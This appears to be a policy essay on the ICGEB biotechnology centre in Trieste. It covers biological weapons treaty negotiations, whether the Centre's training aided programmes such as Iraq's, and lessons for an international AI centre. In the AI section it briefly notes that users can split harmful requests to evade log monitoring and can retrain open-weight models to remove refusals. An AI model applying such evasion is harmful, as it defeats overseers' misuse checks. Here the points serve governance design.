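Funding is the weak point. Developing countries wanted members to pay into the fund by a fixed scale, and India reminded the August 2026 session that the discussion had started with that proposal. Negotiators moved to voluntary contributions in search of a consensus, so the October 2025 draft guarantees money for the Steering Group's annual four-day meeting but not for any project.

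Governments have not even agreed on whose voluntary contributions to accept. Most would accept them from outside donors such as the European Union, which is not a party to the BWC. The United States objected to text that would allow this, without making its reasons clear. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute itself if the EU could not. At one point Niger declined to approve a sentence encouraging parties to contribute, because it wanted to settle the question of other donors first. The chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, remarked that the fund now had no contributions from anyone.

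The draft would let the mechanism work with international organisations, so the Centre could plausibly run some of its projects. The Centre already has laboratories, courses and a way of paying fellows, while the ISU has four staff, or seven if governments accept the draft. But the draft also calls for an international laboratory network and a separate fellowship programme. Unless someone coordinates these with the Centre's work, the BWC could duplicate that work on a smaller scale.

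Progress was slow until 2026, then quite fast. In December 2024 Meyer proposed that governments adopt this mechanism together with one for reviewing scientific developments, but they did not agree (CBW Events, 2024). A year later the working group had settled only about half of its draft report (CBW Events, 2025). By the end of August 2026 governments had agreed, formally or provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of it (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

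That figure probably makes the talks look closer to success than they are. Agreement on each paragraph depends on agreement on the whole, and the text still to be agreed includes many of the hardest questions: who may pay into the fund, when decisions need consensus, and what the annual meeting may decide. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. In August, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, told delegates that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement.

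The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with a video address by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. He warned that artificial intelligence could greatly increase the threat from biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Even if the group adopts its report, the mechanism will not exist until a review conference, due in 2027, or a special conference approves it. The Centre's fellowships do not depend on the outcome, because Norway and Britain pay for them separately.

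### Did anyone join for the benefits?

There seems to be no documented case of a government joining the BWC, or giving up a weapons programme, to obtain this kind of help. The Centre's own benefits gave no country a reason to join the BWC, since a country could receive them without joining.

The cases that might test the theory seem to count against it. Iraq, already a party to the Centre's Statutes, ratified the BWC in 1991 only after losing a war, when the UN Security Council's ceasefire terms invited it to. Egypt has received the Centre's fellowships and grants for more than thirty years and still has not ratified. It usually cites Israel's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which training in Trieste would not change. Israel has also stayed outside the BWC, and because it has a strong biotechnology industry, it has little to gain from Article X.

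Membership of the BWC has nevertheless grown, from 165 parties in December 2011 (Hart and Trapp, 2011, *Science and Technology and their Impacts*) to 189 now. The 24 newcomers include Nepal, Tanzania, Malawi and Côte d'Ivoire, all of which had signed decades earlier without ratifying. These countries might well value help with laboratories, but they had no known interest in biological weapons, and the UN and the European Union were encouraging them to join and offering help with the legal work. Busy parliaments finally reaching the item on their agendas would explain most of these cases. Ratification debates in those parliaments would be the best place to look for evidence that Article X mattered, but nobody appears to have studied them for this purpose.

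Without inspectors, compliance is even harder to assess. Still, biological weapons have not spread widely in the half-century since the treaty took effect, and CBW Events gives the BWC much of the credit. Zanders suggests that other causes were already limiting their spread before there was any cooperation to offer. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had made the use of such weapons shameful, they were difficult to store and handle, and nuclear and advanced conventional weapons could do most of the same military jobs. If most governments never much wanted biological weapons, they would not have needed large benefits to refrain from building them.

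Capacity building could also support the ban without changing any government's mind. A laboratory that can quickly identify an unusual outbreak makes a secret attack harder to carry out and less damaging. The working group's 2025 draft also says that better disease surveillance helps with both natural and deliberate epidemics. This is the strongest argument for Norway's fellowships, and it would also hold for a country outside the BWC. Whether a two-month fellowship is long enough to make a difference depends mostly on the fellow's home laboratory.

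Parties to the BWC are supposed to report each year on matters such as their high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many do not. Norway could test for a modest effect on behaviour by checking whether countries that received fellows in 2025 became more likely to report than similar countries that did not. Ten fellows are too few for a firm conclusion, but a pattern might appear after several rounds.

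The better case for cooperation as an inducement comes from the negotiations in Geneva. The working group decides by consensus, so countries that care most about Article X can hold up measures that others want, such as a scientific review of new risks or further talks on inspections. Negotiators have reordered paragraphs so that the decision on the cooperation mechanism mirrors the one on scientific review, which CBW Events takes as a sign of how closely delegates connect the two. If both mechanisms survive the 2027 conference, sharing technology will have helped to strengthen the treaty. The credit would belong mainly to the offer of a new fund, since forty years of courses and fellowships at the Centre had not secured such a deal.

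## Did its training ever help a weapons programme?

There seems to be no public evidence that anyone the Centre trained went on to work on biological weapons, but few people have been in a position to check. The worry is reasonable, because a fellow could spend three years in Trieste learning to grow cells and purify proteins, then go home and be ordered to use those skills in a secret laboratory. The Centre would not have broken any rule, and it would probably never find out.

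Governments have used foreign training to help weapons programmes before. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, called trained people "the essential element" of a national biological weapons effort. Rihab Taha, later a leading figure in the Iraqi programme, took an advanced degree in Britain. In the 1970s an Iraqi institute under the security services recruited the best graduates of Baghdad's universities, partly by offering them study abroad. Those it chose for biology took a two-month course in laboratory techniques in Baghdad, and some then went to foreign universities. *Biowarfare Lessons, Emerging Biosecurity Issues, and Ways to Monitor Dual-Use Biotechnology Trends* (Purkitt, 2005) reports that South Africa's apartheid government also sent military officers to Britain and the United States for training.

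### The members' records

In *Do Recent Scientific and Technological Advances Lower the Threshold for the Proliferation*, written in late 2006, Koch and Zimmerman rate the technical ability of ten countries known or suspected to be interested in biological weapons. Eight of the ten belong to the Centre: Russia, China, Cuba, India, Pakistan, Iran, Libya and Sudan. This overlap is less alarming than it sounds, because the list mixes proven programmes with suspected ones and includes the United States, which gave up its offensive programme in 1969.

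The table separates established facts from governments' allegations for the members whose histories matter most here. The dates come from the United Nations treaty register.

| Member | Joined | Established | Alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1985 | Made biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War | Resumed work after 1991; investigators found no evidence of it |
| Cuba | 1986 | No biological weapons programme | An American official accused it of weapons research in 2002; US intelligence later became less sure |
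| Russia | 1992 | Inherited a very large Soviet programme | The United States says an offensive programme continues; Russia denies it |
| Syria | 2001 | Used chemical weapons, according to international investigators | Biological weapons work, never proved |
| Iran | 2001 | No biological weapons programme | The United States suspects research that could serve one; Iran denies it |
| South Africa | 2004 | Ran a chemical and biological programme under apartheid | Nothing significant since |
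| Libya | 2008 | Gave up chemical and nuclear programmes from 2003 | Biological weapons work, never proved |

The Soviet Union did not need the Centre, because its weapons programme began decades before the Centre existed and had its own scientists. According to *Biological Inspections in Iraq* (2014), the United States accused Moscow of cheating after 64 people died of anthrax near Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, and Russia joined the Centre that November. By then the more urgent fear was that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. Exchanges of scientists could in principle have spread knowledge from Russia to other members, and checking only trainees would miss that risk.

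Koch and Zimmerman put Cuba in their highest group for technical ability, and that ability was a large part of why American officials were suspicious of it. A poor country that becomes good at making vaccines also becomes more capable of making weapons, so the Centre's successes could lead to accusations even if nobody misused anything.

Iraq is the only member known to have had a biological weapons programme after joining the Centre, so it is the best place to look for a connection.

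### Iraq, where the dates overlap

Iraq's main chemical weapons complex began buying equipment for a small biological group in late 1985, months after Iraq ratified the Centre's Statutes, according to *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a summary by UNMOVIC, the last UN inspection body for Iraq. The timing is probably a coincidence, because the head of the chemical programme had already shown interest in biological weapons in 1983 and the Centre had no working laboratory until 1987.

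Iraqis could have trained at the Centre after that, but no public list seems to show whether any did. The programme moved too quickly to rely on them. It had filled bombs and missile warheads by the 1991 Gulf War, and a doctoral fellow who started in Trieste in 1987 would have come home in 1990 at the earliest. Iraq relied on people who were already trained, and the founding generation had studied at home or at Western universities.

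The programme also took much of what it needed from legitimate civilian institutions. In 1988 Iraq tried to buy large fermenters abroad, but the suppliers could not get export licences. It took fermenters from a veterinary laboratory instead, and in 1990 it took over a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant that a foreign company had built. According to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, more than 200 foreign suppliers provided major items for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and many did not know what their goods were for.

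That is the closest parallel to the Centre's position. An Iraqi who had learned vaccine production in Trieste with good intentions might have been working at that plant when the weapons programme began there. Even a thorough interview about the trainee's motives would have revealed nothing wrong.

Another risk is that a visitor may come to a scientific meeting or course for its contacts and materials as well as its teaching. The Iraq Survey Group reports that one of Iraq's weapons scientists tried and failed to obtain a particularly dangerous strain of anthrax while attending a workshop in 1989. The Group does not connect the workshop with the Centre.

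### How much does the silence prove?

Neither UNMOVIC's summary of the Iraqi programme nor the Iraq Survey Group's account of how Iraq built up its scientific staff mentions the Centre. This is some evidence that the Centre's training did not help the programme, because investigators spent years questioning Iraqi scientists and traced where several of them had studied.

UNMOVIC's published account of procurement doesn't settle the matter even for Iraq, because it deliberately leaves out the names of supplier countries, companies and individuals. In an earlier report (United Nations, 1999), inspectors warned that the annexes did not cover know-how in depth and that several governments had yet to answer questions about what Iraq had bought. Skills are also harder to trace than goods, because a fellowship doesn't leave the trail of invoices and quantities that a purchase does. Iraq admitted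 in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents in bulk, after inspectors pressed it to account for its imports of the nutrients used to grow microbes.

Inspectors can miss a great deal even with unrestricted access. They visited Iraq's foot-and-mouth vaccine plant between 1991 and 1995 and judged it legitimate. They learned of its past use in the weapons programme only when Iraq admitted it in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the programme, defected to Jordan.

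The absence of reports means much less for other members. In *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, Kraatz-Wadsack, a former UN inspector, describes the work there from 1995 to 1998 as the only case of international monitoring for biological weapons. No international body has had a comparable mandate to find out what former trainees do in Iran, Syria or Russia. Intelligence agencies may have tried, but they seldom publish what they find.

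Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10 per cent chance that a country's weapons programme had used someone the Centre trained. If investigators had an even chance of discovering and publishing such a case, the lack of a published case would lower that estimate to about 5 per cent. If they had only a 1 in 50 chance, the estimate would stay at just under 10 per cent. Investigators' chances were probably closer to the first figure in Iraq and to the second in most other member countries.

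It would still be unfair to demand that the Centre prove its training never helped a weapons programme. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concludes that proving a negative is very difficult for any country under inspection, and often impossible. The Centre could hardly prove one for thousands of people across dozens of countries.

It could, however, narrow the uncertainty by comparing its list of former fellows with the people and institutes named in inspection reports and sanctions lists. It should ask questions about any match before drawing a conclusion, because some would be hard to interpret. ICGEB's governor for Syria works at that country's Atomic Energy Commission, which is an Affiliated Centre. Pakistan's affiliate is part of its own atomic energy commission, which has faced American export restrictions since 1998 because of the country's nuclear programme. Neither fact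 is evidence of biological weapons, since such commissions often do ordinary crop research, using radiation to breed new varieties.

### Skilled hands or a working organisation?

How much the Centre's training could help a weapons programme depends partly on how important tacit knowledge is, which has long been disputed. In the 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that none had succeeded using published papers alone, and that the successful laboratories had been in contact with people who had already built one. If the same is true of biology, hands-on training is the most sensitive thing the Centre transfers, and export controls on equipment do little to limit it.

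Other scholars put more weight on organisation. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an American specialist on biological weapons, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that skilled people achieve little unless they can work together for years under competent managers. Training a fellow in New Delhi does not supply that organisation. Secrecy makes such collaboration harder, because a programme that keeps its teams apart stops them from learning from one another.

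Iraq's first attempt supports this view. It had some of the country's best graduates and access to foreign universities, yet the government closed it in 1978 for poor results. Purkitt reports that investigators blamed extensive fraud by senior managers. When Iraq tried again in the 1980s, it increasingly chose staff for loyalty over skill, according to the Iraq Survey Group. In South Africa, Purkitt found, weak oversight and alleged profiteering by managers also helped derail the work. Koch and Zimmerman add that, over fifty years, only states with considerable scientific ability and a lot of money pursued serious weapons development. They found no hard evidence that the weakest states under suspicion had ever produced a usable weapon.

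*Biotechnology and the Third World* (Zilinskas, 1988) provides some indirect evidence. Raymond Zilinskas, later a historian of the Soviet weapons programme, had worked at UNIDO, where his main task was to help set up the Centre. He examined what four UN agencies, including UNIDO, had done for biotechnology in Egypt, Thailand and Venezuela. The little help available had gone to research, and almost nothing connected the researchers with industry. One Thai company bought a palm oil processing method from Britain although a Thai university was working on the same problem. If a skill could not get from a university to a company in the same country, it would not easily have reached a weapons factory.

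This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a government can order scientists and equipment into a weapons programme, as Iraq did with its vaccine plant, while a palm oil company has to persuade scientists to work for it. Since 1988, the Centre has also taught production methods directly to companies, which has done much to close the gap that Zilinskas described.

The two views are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. Training is necessary for a weapons programme but far from sufficient. The Soviet Union had so many biologists that a few more from Trieste would have made no difference, and a country with neither laboratories nor money could not have made a weapon with one returning fellow. The Centre's help would matter most to a determined government that had money and buildings but lacked a particular skill. For such a government, a three-year fellowship or a course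 in industrial production would be much more useful than one of ICGEB's biosecurity fellowships, which usually last two months.

Such a government can also find the skill in more places than it could in the 1980s. The National Research Council's *Life Sciences and Related Fields* (2011), an American expert report for the BWC, describes laboratory kits that come with step-by-step instructions, and companies that sequence or make DNA to order. These kits and services replace some of the skill that biologists once had to learn at the bench. By 2008 more than a third of scientific articles had authors in more than one country, so the Centre was one of many routes by which techniques crossed borders. These alternatives reduce both the harm and the good that any single fellowship could add.

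### Who checks the trainees?

The Centre's fellows pass through several checks, but most of these were not designed to prevent misuse. Requiring the home government to endorse long fellowships might stop an extremist already known to officials, but not a trainee sent by a government with a weapons programme. ICGEB (2017) set no limit on how many fellowship applications a member could endorse. Endorsement by a civilian ministry also offers little reassurance, since Iraq bought laboratory equipment for its weapons programme through its ministries of agriculture, health and oil.

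The host state issues the visa. The Statutes require it to do so promptly, which could conflict with its duty under Article III of the BWC not to help others get weapons. An Italian official with good evidence against an applicant would presumably rely on the BWC and refuse the visa. A vague suspicion would be harder to act on, because it would not clearly justify breaching the Statutes.

In 2006 the UN Security Council called on all states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that would help Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The measure did not include biology, so an Iranian biologist could train in Trieste without breaching it. It lapsed in 2016 and returned in September 2025, although Iran, Russia and China dispute that it is in force.

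The supervisor is probably the best safeguard while the fellow is in the laboratory. Supervisors see the work every day and may notice an odd interest in a dangerous microbe, and the duty to publish makes it harder to keep a project secret. But they no longer see the work once the fellow goes home, which is when any diversion would most likely begin.

Some countries screen foreign students much more directly. Since 2007 Britain has required many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects, including some areas of biology, to get clearance from the Foreign Office before applying for a visa. It extended the rule to visiting researchers in 2021. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allies are exempt. American consular officials can send visa applications from people in sensitive fields to Washington for a security review. American law also bars most citizens of countries the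 government lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, from handling certain dangerous pathogens.

These systems draw on intelligence that a small research centre will never have. But they also delay or turn away honest students, and governments rarely publish enough to show how many dangerous ones the systems stop. Rules based on nationality can also fail in court. The Dutch government barred Iranians from certain nuclear facilities and courses, but the country's supreme court ruled in 2012 that this was unjustified discrimination.

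The Centre could not easily copy the British system, because Britain would screen citizens of most of the countries on its Board. A check based on the proposed work would suit it better. Everyone who applied to work in a Level 3 laboratory or learn industrial production, Italians included, could answer the same questions about their employer and their plans, and someone outside the host group could review the answers. This would give the Centre a record to consult if a concern arose later, though it would not catch a well-prepared liar.

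Stricter rules elsewhere may also make the Centre's checks more important. Purkitt predicted that tighter American controls after September 2001 would lead future weapons scientists to train in Asia, Africa and Latin America instead of the West. Two of the Centre's three laboratories are in those regions.

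## Which features carry over to AI, and which do not?

Nobody appears to have proposed the Centre as a model for AI. Writers on international AI institutions usually draw analogies with larger or better-known bodies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting access to AI models may make them less safe, cites a 2023 catalogue of seven kinds of institution proposed for AI, in which the IAEA is one of the most frequent examples. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) uses the UN's climate panel and similar bodies as models for reaching scientific agreement. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) comes closest, because it asks how to share AI with developing countries. It studies three models for doing so: CERN, the UN Development Programme and the Global Fund, which pays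 for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

UNIDO, which created the Centre, now has its own AI programme. In 2023 it launched an alliance called AIM Global, which has over 200 partners, according to a UNIDO article published by the OPEC Fund (2026). UNIDO's *Alliance Structure* describes a central institute, regional hubs in Europe, Africa and Latin America, and principles for responsible use that participants sign. The UN-led partnership eTrade for all reports that UNIDO is supporting national AI centres in Serbia, Ethiopia, Panama, Tajikistan, Tanzania and Belarus. Four of these countries belong to the Centre and a fifth, Tajikistan, is joining.

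The resemblance is obvious, but UNIDO does not seem to have presented the Centre as a precedent. UNIDO's alliance also works mainly with industry. In Tajikistan, for example, it helps garment makers design prototypes with AI. The comparison that follows is therefore new and untested in debate.

### Skills, models and computing power

The Centre mostly transfers laboratory skills. An AI centre could share engineering skills, computing power and models, and some of these spread much more easily than others.

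The UNIDO article says that digital intelligence "scales at near-zero marginal cost", which is true of copying an AI model because it is a set of files. The Centre's production strains also multiply cheaply, but a company that receives one still needs fermenters, purification equipment and people who know how to use them. Someone who copies a model needs only enough chips to run it, and it works as well for them as for its owner.

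Computing power is more like the Centre's fermenters. It is expensive and scarce, and a chip running a job for Kenya cannot run one for Peru at the same time. An institution can therefore ration computing power more easily than the other two, and it is the only one of the three that the institution can switch off.

The closest AI equivalent to what fellows learn in Trieste is engineering skill. People who train models learn how to clean data, notice when a training run has gone wrong and tell whether a test result is real, and they learn much of this from colleagues. But AI systems can now write and debug much of the code and explain it to beginners on demand, so a lack of tacit knowledge is less of a barrier in AI than in biology. Courses would do better to focus on choosing problems, checking results and keeping systems secure.

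### Who holds the frontier?

The governments that led biotechnology in 1983 stayed out of the Centre, but much of the science was in journals and universities, so a new institute could catch up by hiring well, as Trieste did when it hired Falaschi. AI is much more closed. Companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022 and universities produced three, according to Stanford University figures quoted by the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination. A few companies, mostly American, now own the strongest models and keep their weights and many of their methods secret.

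Governments would be limited in what they could bring to an AI centre. The United States, for example, could contribute money and scientists, but not the models, because companies own them. The centre would need contracts with those companies, which would probably want influence in return. The World Health Organization faced a similar problem when it drew up guidance on AI in health. It took technical advice from companies, had experts screen it, and left the decisions to governments. An AI centre could do the same and give companies no vote.

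Hiring would be harder too. Young biologists can accept the Centre's modest stipends because universities rarely pay them much either, but leading AI companies pay experienced researchers many times as much. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from arms control and similar agreements, suggests that technical people may prefer an institution with a positive mission to one that only polices. That is plausible, and the Centre's staff may be an example, but a mission will not make up for all of the difference in pay.

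### What would €33.5 million buy?

In 2025 the Centre had about €33.5 million, made up of a core budget of €20.23 million and outside funding of €13.22 million. This understates its running costs, because Italy lends it some 8,000 square metres of buildings for free. Senato della Repubblica's *Ratifica ed esecuzione dell'Accordo tra il Governo della Repubblica italiana* (2022) also sets aside €620,000 a year for major maintenance. CERN, which the UN paper uses as a model, costs more than a billion Swiss francs a year, about thirty times as much as the Centre.

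An AI centre with the same €33.5 million would have about $38.5 million, assuming a euro buys $1.15. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a price of $2.82 an hour for renting an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. The whole budget would pay for 13.7 million hours, or about 1,560 chips running all year, with nothing left for staff.

A more realistic plan would spend the core budget on people and teaching, and the outside funding on chips. How much computing the outside funding buys depends heavily on the price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for an H100 had reached $2.35 an hour by March 2026. Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity that customers reserve and prepay, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). For the newest generation of chips, Sarı's *Cloud GPU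 Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 in November 2026 for customers who rent without a long contract.

| Chip and terms | Price per hour | Chips all year for €33.5 million | Chips all year for €13.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (March 2026) | $2.35 | 1,870 | 740 |
| H100, SemiAnalysis index | $2.82 | 1,560 | 610 |
| Newest generation, no long contract | $5.45 | 810 | 320 |
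| H100, reserved from Amazon | $5.97 | 740 | 290 |

At the index price, the outside funding would pay to rent 610 H100 chips, or about nine for each of 69 members. A standard server has eight H100s and 640 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or 500 if engineers compress it to half a byte. Each member could therefore just about run a very large open-weight model for a few users, or adapt smaller ones to its needs.

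Teaching would be cheap, since renting a chip for each of ten trainees for a week would cost about $4,700. A CRP grant of €25,000 a year could cover the rental of one H100 for the whole year with some money left over, though the Centre's limit on equipment would rule out buying one.

The full budget is too small to build a leading model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024. The budget would cover almost five runs of that size, but DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments. Meta reported 30.8 million H100-hours for the largest of its Llama 3.1 models that year, more than twice what the budget could buy. The leading companies have since moved on to much larger runs.

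Chip rental prices can also rise faster than governments pay their contributions. One-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, and chips available without a contract sold out. Longer contracts typically require a quarter of the price upfront. An institution that has to wait for dozens of finance ministries to pay would struggle to secure chips in such a market. A host state could help by contributing chips and electricity directly, as Italy contributes buildings.

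### Publication and immunity

The Centre's duty to publish, set out in its Statutes, would be riskier in AI. In biology, a reader who wants to use a published result still has to make it work in the lab. A trained model is arguably a research result too, and publishing its weights gives every reader the capability itself. If an AI centre copied the clause word for word, it could withhold a model to protect a patent but not because the model was dangerous. It would be better to publish by default and let a named committee delay a release for a fixed period, with written reasons.

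The Centre's legal immunity would also have different effects at an AI centre. L'Indipendente quotes a part of Italy's host agreement that makes the Centre's archives inviolable, along with all documents and materials it uses, wherever in Italy they are and whoever holds them. At an AI centre, this would cover the logs of what users asked a model to do. Members would want that protection, because few governments would let their scientists use a machine whose records the host's intelligence service could read. But it would also keep police investigating a cyberattack from seeing the logs unless the director agreed to hand them over.

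The exemption from import and export restrictions would be of limited use to an AI centre. It might let the centre send servers from the host state to other members without a licence from that state, but it would not bind the United States, whose controls on advanced chips can still apply when a buyer ships them on to another country.

### Can anyone see what happens afterwards?

The Centre has never been able to monitor or control how its fellows use their training after they go home. An institution sharing AI can keep such control if it runs the model on its own computers and lets members use it over the internet. Every request then passes through those computers, so staff can look for signs of misuse, limit what a user may do and close an account.

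If members download the model, its spread is harder to trace than the spread of expertise in biology. A former fellow has a name, a passport and probably an employer, while a downloaded file can pass between any number of people without anyone keeping a record.

Misuse would still be hard to detect from the logs, and monitoring would catch careless users more often than skilled ones. An attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, and a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

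### The case for copying the Centre

Shared ownership is probably the ICGEB's most valuable feature. Rivals such as India and Pakistan have equal votes on the Board and keep working together there. The Global Fund, by contrast, weights votes on strategic matters by contribution. Weighted votes would reassure rich donors to an AI centre, but poorer members would have less reason to see it as theirs.

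The Centre is also cheap and permanent. It offers grants every year, so a scientist who is turned down once can plan to apply again. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says that most current projects to help countries with AI come in phases, without continuous institutional support or a way to pass on knowledge. It calls for a "controllable and secure multilateral mechanism" to share technology.

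The enset project in Ethiopia is a good example of what small grants can do. ICGEB reports that it improved food security for hundreds of thousands of people. An AI equivalent might be speech recognition for a language that large companies ignore, so that farmers who cannot read could ask about crop diseases by telephone. A local researcher would choose the problem, the computing would be affordable, and the system would be almost useless to an attacker.

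Supporters could add that the Centre teaches norms along with skills. A fellow who learns to handle a virus also learns to handle it safely, and AI engineers could learn to test a model for dangerous abilities while learning to build one. This is sensible, but the Centre's record is only weak evidence for it, because its code of conduct came to receive little attention and nobody seems to have tracked how its trainees behaved.

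### The case against

The Centre's members do not promise peaceful use, and that omission would matter more in AI. The Biological Weapons Convention at least bans biological weapons, but no comparable worldwide treaty bans hostile uses of AI, so an AI centre that set no conditions of its own could not rely on a treaty to prohibit them.

The Centre also has no means of verification, and adding one later would be slow. *Governing dual-use technologies* finds that the Biological Weapons Convention has struggled to keep up with advances in synthetic biology, and that many international bodies lack direct enforcement powers. The Centre's Statutes took more than ten years to come into force. If an AI treaty took as long, AI would have changed in ways its drafters did not foresee by the time it took effect.

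The absence of leading powers would also do more damage in AI than in biotechnology. If a country outside the Centre refused to sell it a fermenter, the Centre could usually find another supplier. American companies design most advanced AI chips and own most of the best models, so the US government could leave an AI centre with little to share. It might well want to do so, because a body with the Centre's membership would include China, Russia and Iran but not the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2025 proposal for a UN agency for AI that would start with talks between the United States and China. Starting with those talks makes sense, although they could easily fail.

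Much of this disagreement depends on what the institution would share. The objections are fairly weak if it would offer courses, small grants and modest computing power, but very strong if it would give the most capable models to 69 governments.

### What changes when anyone can download a model?

The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, which weakens both arguments.

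Open weights make membership in an AI centre less attractive, because a government can get a very good model without joining. It still needs chips, electricity, engineers, and tests of how well the model works in its own languages. These are much closer to what the Centre already provides in biology, so open weights make the Centre a better guide to what an AI centre should offer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes an earlier suggestion that groups of states build large computing facilities for the global South, which would spread the risk and save money through scale.

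The objections about misuse are also somewhat weaker for AI. Teaching someone to use a public model adds less danger than giving them a secret one, and a hostile government could get the same training elsewhere. But public models also make vetting less effective, because a member that fails a security check can download a model nearly as good, retrain it to remove its built-in refusals, and run it without monitoring.

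Vetting can still give defenders time to prepare. Suppose a company finishes a model in January that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and an open-weight model matches it in June. If an AI centre gave vetted teams access in January, hospitals and banks in its member states would have five months to repair their systems before attackers could get an equally capable model. From June, vetting for the first model would mostly inconvenience legitimate users. Restrictions should therefore have expiry dates, and staff should review them whenever a comparable open-weight model appears.

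This reasoning holds only if companies keep releasing the weights of strong models. They could stop for commercial reasons, or their governments could stop them. If an AI centre relied entirely on open weights, its models would then fall further behind every month, and it would need agreements with companies after all.

### What should an AI centre do differently?

The AI institution's treaty should set conditions of membership from the start, because governments that dislike a later amendment can decline to ratify it, as they can at the Centre. Members would promise not to use the institution's training or computing for attacks, and the Board could suspend a member's access by a two-thirds vote in which that member took no part. The drafters should leave out the Centre's ban on intellectual property rules that are "prejudicial to any Member", because a suspended government would surely cite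 it against the suspension.

Strict conditions would keep some countries out, including some whose scientists most need the help. An AI centre could reduce this problem by leaving introductory courses open to everyone and applying the conditions only to access to computing and advanced models.

Training should be separate from regulation. An AI centre that taught regulators would have an even stronger interest in favourable rulings than the Centre has in biotechnology, because it would be lending out the models those regulators assessed. It could send its engineers to teach regulators how models fail, while another body chose the syllabus, examined the students and tested the models. However, few countries have enough AI experts to staff two institutions, and a body that only regulates may struggle to recruit.

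Access should come in stages. The Centre has two useful precedents. Its staff do high-containment experiments for outsiders, and it pays CRP grants in instalments.

Suppose a team in Nairobi wants to predict cholera outbreaks. It could start with an open-weight model and a small allowance of computing after giving only its members' names and employer. If its first report showed progress, it could apply for a hundred times as much computing for a named purpose. If it later needed a restricted model trained on dangerous pathogens, the institution's staff would run the model and send back only the predictions. Most projects would never need such a model, so few people would face the closest checks.

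The host agreement should include a right of inspection, which Italy's agreement with the Centre lacks. Outsiders would also learn more from inspecting a data centre than from inspecting a microbiology laboratory. Inspectors can count chips, and an H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 610 of them would use up to about 430 kilowatts before cooling. If the electricity meter showed much more than that, the institution would have to explain the difference.

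Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing, just as finding a fermenter doesn't show what its owner plans to grow. Inspectors would also need to compare a sample of jobs with the projects the institution had approved. The host would find it harder to use a joint team from several members, arriving without notice, for spying than to use its own officials. The contents of users' requests could stay sealed unless the team found evidence of misuse.

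The Centre could test a version of this in biology. It planned to open the call for bids to host its Latin American Component in June 2026, and its Board next meets in Trieste on 18 and 19 May 2027. The governors could ask every bidder to accept safety inspections, and people designing an AI centre would learn whether governments and scientists find such inspections acceptable.

Finally, an AI centre needs somewhere for people to report incidents, which the Centre's code of conduct did not provide. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, a UN advisory body on AI has listed incident reporting among the functions international governance should perform. An AI centre could assign this job to one office that is separate from its research and training teams and has a duty to protect people who report in good faith.

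Staff and users would tell that office about stolen weights, successful attempts to bypass a safeguard, and serious harm from a model the institution had supplied. The office would have to hold back some reports until the flaws they describe were repaired, because releasing them earlier would help attackers. But it should warn every member about a theft of weights within a day or two, even if that embarrasses the host, because nobody can recall the files.
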